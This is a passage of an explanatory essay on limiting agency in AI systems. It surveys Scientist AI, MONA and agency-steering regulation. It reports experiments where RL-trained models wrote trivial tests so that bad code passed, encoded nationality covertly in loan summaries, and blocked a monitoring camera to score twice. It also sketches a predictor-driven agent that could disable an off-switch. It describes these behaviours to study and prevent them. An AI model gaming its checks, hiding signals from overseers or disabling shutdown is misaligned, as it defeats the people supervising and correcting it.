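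During training, the recorded actions are fixed, so nothing the system remembers can change what happens next, but after deployment its memory does affect events. Suppose the system stores a false memory that its user asked for a shopping list. It writes the list and loses 1 point of approval because nobody wanted one. If the list then prevents a half-point mistake on each of ten later occasions, the false memory has gained the system 4 points overall. The system still takes the action that seems most approved at the time, but it now plans through its choice of what to remember.

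Christiano's extreme case, which he calls facetious, is a system that falsely remembers being told to build another AI devoted to maximising its approval. The argument depends on S being far more powerful than any system available when Christiano wrote it. Its weakest step is the assumption that S would exploit a connection between memory and events even though doing so was never rewarded in training.

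Today's agents can acquire long-run aims more directly, because training that gives every token in an attempt the same final score rewards an agent's notes and reasoning for what they lead to. Christiano suggested one possible fix, which was to have people approve of each memory as well as each action, but he worried that engineers would then have to work out how the system should store its knowledge. The fix looks more practical for a coding agent that keeps its plans in text files, although a reviewer who reads the files still can't read the model's activations.

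### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most ambitious attempt to get intelligence without agency is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed in *Superintelligent Agents*. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of things a system can do). They want to keep the intelligence and limit the other two. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the idea.

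Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the latest version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Before training, software would convert ordinary text into records of who said what. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company says its product is safe. The training data records that the company said this, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. Similarly, the Predictor would treat a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off as evidence that somebody wrote the story, not as a way of talking to copy.

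The other main requirement is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never favours a Predictor because of what its deployed predictions cause. This excludes RL on real-world results. It also excludes choosing between versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after release, because that would favour forecasts that make themselves come true. For example, a public forecast that a bank will fail may cause a bank run that makes it fail.

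A separate program releases or withholds each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld, then compares the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise from −6.9 to −4.6, a difference of 2.3. With a threshold of 2, the program would withhold the answer.

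The safety argument ends in an inequality:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the highest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with about the same training error, before training has favoured any of them. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

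Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. To advance a harmful plan, a Predictor would have to keep underestimating the danger on many separate questions in ways that fit together, but most inaccurate Predictors make unrelated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be modest because training contains no signal that rewards harmful results.

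The inequality is easy to establish, but the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Networks that can write software are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them, so the rarity of dangerous networks is reassuring only if nothing in training favours them. Training might favour them, because a good Predictor has to model how people plan and deceive, and it could conceivably use the same machinery for its own planning and deception. Bengio and colleagues accept that an optimiser hidden in the weights remains a concern, but reply that it would have to distort many predictions, which training penalises, or be exposed by the explanations the system has to give. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it has little opportunity for the kind of planning that Christiano describes.

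There is little experimental evidence yet, so it is unknown whether such a Predictor would match the best language models, even at answering questions. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion of text must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale.

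### Rewarding foresight instead of results

A less drastic approach keeps the agent but changes what it can learn from. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step. So that the agent is still useful for longer tasks, an overseer judges how helpful each step will be later and adds that judgement to the reward.

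Ordinary RL: choose the action with the highest (reward now + expected later rewards)

MONA: choose the action with the highest (reward now + overseer's approval)

Suppose a system can take a reward of 1 now or wait for a reward of 10. Under MONA, the later reward never affects the value of waiting. The system learns to wait if the overseer realises that waiting is worthwhile and gives it an approval of 5. Otherwise, it takes the 1. A system trained this way can learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

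Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where an agent could cheat by using one step to prepare for another. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary RL taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, so that bad code would pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

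In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the gap between a Welsh teacher's income and expenses as a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned of "very little disposable income" for an otherwise identical English teacher. When the researchers changed the nationality on an application, the model trained with ordinary RL made much worse decisions, while the MONA model's decisions were unaffected.

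The last setting was a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the original contrast from the published data, then replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned to judge from examples.

| Training | Episodes with cheating | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
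|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the bottom row is not much of a success, because an agent that rarely does anything useful also has few chances to cheat. Heath thinks the agent probably did so little because it had too little training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original. The experiment leaves open whether a realistic overseer can make MONA both safe and useful.

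The overseer also has to judge the step without seeing how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and using its score as the approval. The cheating came back because the agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Having to withhold results is a problem for developers, since results are the cheapest and most reliable feedback they have on long tasks.

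MONA would probably never have produced Move 37, because no overseer would have approved of it. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that, on questions that required following a chain of facts, a model that took whichever next step looked best became much less accurate as the chains got longer, and that looking ahead helped. The scores in that study didn't anticipate later steps, whereas an overseer's would, so the result is a warning about bad overseers more than about MONA. Farquhar and colleagues see MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can't follow. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

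MONA also has no effect on cheating within a single step, such as hard-coding the answers to a test, and it does not remove tendencies the model picked up elsewhere in training. The trained system is still an agent, since it selects steps that the overseer expects to contribute to later success, but it loses the incentive to find routes to success that nobody foresaw.

### Setting limits on agency

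Governments could also restrict agency directly, if someone could measure it. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose three dimensions: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. They would train a probe to measure each dimension from the model's activations, then use "agency sliders" to raise or lower it by adding or subtracting the corresponding direction in those activations.

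With a measure of agency, regulators could require tests before deployment, set lower limits for sensitive industries and ban systems above a certain level. Insurers could charge more for agents that score high, much as they once pushed carmakers to add airbags. An agent that runs critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, so that it does its job reliably without making its own decisions.

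Boddy and Joseph report no experiments, but *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) offers a partial test of their idea. Yap looked for directions in an open Qwen model that corresponded to five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. Adding the autonomy direction at twice its basic strength cut the model's requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. This direction therefore more or less works as a way to control autonomy, at least for increasing it. At more than five times the basic strength, the model stopped producing usable output.

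The other results are less encouraging. Steering didn't reliably change persistence at any strength. All five directions mainly changed whether the model acted or asked the user, and even adding the deference direction made it ask *less* often. Two probes read their traits from the same part of the network almost equally well, but only one of the two directions produced new behaviour when added. A regulator could therefore measure a trait accurately without being able to adjust it, and it may not be possible to combine low independence with high persistence. Yap tested only one model, in scenarios of at most five turns, which is very short for a test of persistence.

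For now, developers rely on limits in the harness. Safin and Balta call the choice of tools the most direct way to control agency, though under the definition used here, it controls reach rather than agency. They also recommend building restrictions into each tool so that it rejects forbidden requests whatever the model does. Of 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), eight restricted their agents' tools, five simplified what the agents were supposed to achieve, and 14 checked whether the agents had done their tasks correctly. Operational autonomy is a design decision, so these limits can work well in a particular product. But they leave the model's weights unchanged, so another customer may use the same model without them.

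### Putting a predictor in a loop

The same problem affects Scientist AI. A short program that runs in a loop, like the one Greenblatt described, can use a good Predictor to pursue a goal. The program queries the Predictor for the probability that each possible action will achieve the goal, then carries out the most promising one.

If the Predictor gives one way of repairing a server a 60% chance of success and another 85%, the program tries the second. If that fails, the probabilities change and the program tries something else. This system adapts to the effects of its actions and finds new ways around obstacles, so it has agency, although its training never rewarded agency. *Superintelligent Agents* concedes that someone could turn Scientist AI into an unguarded agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and feeding back what happens.

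Reid and colleagues note that a harness is necessary for a competent agent but not sufficient, because the ability has to come from the model. A poor predictor in a loop would be a poor agent, but as the Predictor improves, so does any agent that someone builds from it. Even if developers keep agency out of the weights, a short program could still turn a strong predictor into a very capable agent.

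People can read and replace the goal in such a program, so it is much less likely to have goal autonomy than a model whose aims may be in its weights. But the program could still pursue a badly chosen goal, or disable an off-switch because doing so made success more likely.

The proposed design uses the Predictor to check actions. In *AI Safety*, an agentic scaffold might suggest installing a software patch, and the Predictor would forecast the consequences. But the design still needs a source of proposed actions. A long task has far too many possible plans to list, and the easiest source of good ones is a language model trained by RL, which could have aims of its own.

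A program that searches a very large number of plans can choose a dangerous one because the Predictor is imperfect, even if the Predictor has no hidden aims. Suppose the program considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous, and the Predictor misses 1% of the dangerous ones. On average, one dangerous plan gets through, and the program will choose it if it is also the most effective. Bengio and colleagues' proof does not cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor, and LawZero describes such agents as a direction of its current research.
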